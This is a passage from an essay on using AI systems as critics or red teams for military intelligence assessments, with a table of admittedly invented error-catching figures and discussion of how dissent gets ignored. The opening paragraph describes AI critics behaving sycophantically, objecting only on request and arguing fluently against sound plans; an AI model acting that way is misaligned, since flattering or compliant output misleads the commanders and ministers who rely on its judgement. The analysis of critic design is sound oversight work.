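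AI critics can also be sycophantic. *Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement* (Srivatsan, 2026), by a retired Indian naval officer, proposes a "dissent mode" in which the AI must argue against the commander's preferred plan. But a model that objects on request is still doing what its user asked, and it will produce a fluent case against a sound plan as readily as against a bad one. Before relying on such a critic, an agency could test it on old assessments, some right and some wrong, and count how many of its serious objections were to the wrong ones.

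### When the critic shares the adviser's blind spots

The cheapest AI critic is a second copy of the adviser with different instructions. The errors it can catch depend on why the adviser made them. In a hypothetical set of 100 assessments, the adviser gets 20 wrong. In eight of these, it ranked the decisive item so low that nobody saw it. In seven, it misread an item, as the image program did when it mistook launchers for lorries. In the other five, it had the right facts but reasoned badly from them. The table gives invented but plausible figures for how many of these errors different critics might catch.

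| Critic | Missing evidence (8) | Misread evidence (7) | Bad reasoning (5) | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same forty items | 0 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Different model, same forty items | 0 | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| Same model, separate sources | 5 | 0 | 4 | 11 |
| Different model, separate sources | 5 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Human with separate sources and raw images | 5 | 5 | 3 | 7 |

A second copy of the model can spot a contradiction between two paragraphs, but it can't mention an intercept it never received, and it will probably identify lorries wherever the first copy did. It may also be worse at checking reasoning than the table implies. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues found that models asked to review their own answers without outside feedback often failed to improve them and sometimes made them worse. Newer models are better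 at checking their work, but they still can't supply missing evidence.

A critic that uses a different model can catch some misreadings, but fewer than one might expect, because models from different companies share many errors. When the adviser has missed evidence, separate data helps most. Giving the critic all 9,000 items isn't enough if it searches them with the adviser's ranking method, because it may rank the same intercept too low to be noticed. It needs another search method, a random sample, or reports from a different collector.

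Unlike either model, a human critic can telephone the unit that took the photographs, ask what a German interrogator thought of his source, recognise a deception she has seen before, and take responsibility for an objection. But she is slow. If she has time to review only 20 of the 100 assessments, chosen at random, she will catch between two and three errors, fewer than the four that the cheapest AI critic finds by reading all of them. Her time is better spent on the assessments where an error would do the most harm.

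A weak critic also gives false reassurance. Of the 96 assessments to which the second copy raises no objection, 16 are still wrong, or one in six. A minister who believes the critic is as good as the human in the table would expect about one in twelve to be wrong. She would have been better informed if the report had said plainly that the model had checked its own work.

Srivatsan warns that agreement between systems trained on the same assumptions "is not validation, it is an echo", and wants agencies to run independent models with different starting assumptions. Under his rule, a person must step in when the models disagree, while agreement raises confidence. This rule misses errors that the models share, because the models agree in those cases. An agency could look for such errors by having a human critic review a random sample of unanimous answers.

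He also argues that AI systems often generate the unlikely scenario but rank it so low that it ends up in an annex. He supports this with episodes from the 2026 war with Iran, including the school strike at Minab, which he attributes to AI targeting. Press accounts of Minab point instead to a failure to link two databases, and the public record does not show how American planning software ranked Iran's options. The mechanism is still plausible, because a critic's correct objection has no effect if the software places it where nobody reads it.

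### Who hears the objection

Written dissent has often failed to influence decisions. Senator Wallop, a member of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, complained that for years the agencies had confined dissent from the Soviet estimates to "little footnotes". Hart replied that the ordinary procedure already allowed dissent and that departments frequently used it. Both may have been right, because a procedure can allow dissent without requiring anyone to respond to it.

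Micah Zenko, who studied red teams for a 2015 book, argues that a red team depends first on a leader who wants the exercise and is willing to act on bad news. He also warns that people ignore a red team in an obscure office, and that one too close to the team it criticises begins to share that team's views. Britain's challenge office sits under the defence secretary, which gives it access to the top but makes its influence depend heavily on one politician's interest. In 1977 the new US president, Jimmy Carter, abolished the board that had commissioned Team B.

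It also matters who owns an AI critic. Chivvis and Kavanagh warn that an AI adviser will probably reflect the assumptions of the department that built it, and that the richest departments will build the best systems. If the Pentagon owns both the adviser and the critic, their advice may differ on which targets to strike but never on whether to strike. A critic commissioned by the State Department might also address whether to strike.

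Several rules could make an objection harder to ignore. Srivatsan wants commanders to write down before an operation what observations would prove their assumptions wrong. In the brigade's case, the chief might commit to reopening the "exercise" verdict if field hospitals ask for blood. An analyst who finds that request then does not have to argue against four colleagues and a machine's recommendation, because the chief has already agreed that it would reopen the question. Srivatsan also proposes a Red Cell Officer who can bypass the normal chain of command and must certify that someone has considered the dissent. Certification could easily become a formality, so the chief should also have to write a short answer to the strongest objection.

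Any critic who must always object risks being treated as routine. If the AI critic in the first row of the table also challenged a quarter of the 80 correct assessments, it would raise 20 false objections along with its four good ones. Busy staff would soon learn that five out of six objections are false and start to click past them, as they might with the adviser's sources. Limiting the critic to its most serious objection, or using it only on decisions that are hard to reverse, would give people more reason to read it.

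An agency can find out whether dissent has become a ritual by recording who or what raised each objection, whether the assessment changed, and which side later events supported. If only two of 200 objections in a year changed an assessment, the critics may have been poor or the leaders may not have listened. The outcomes would help to tell which. If the critics were right 40 times, for example, the main problem was probably that leaders did not listen.
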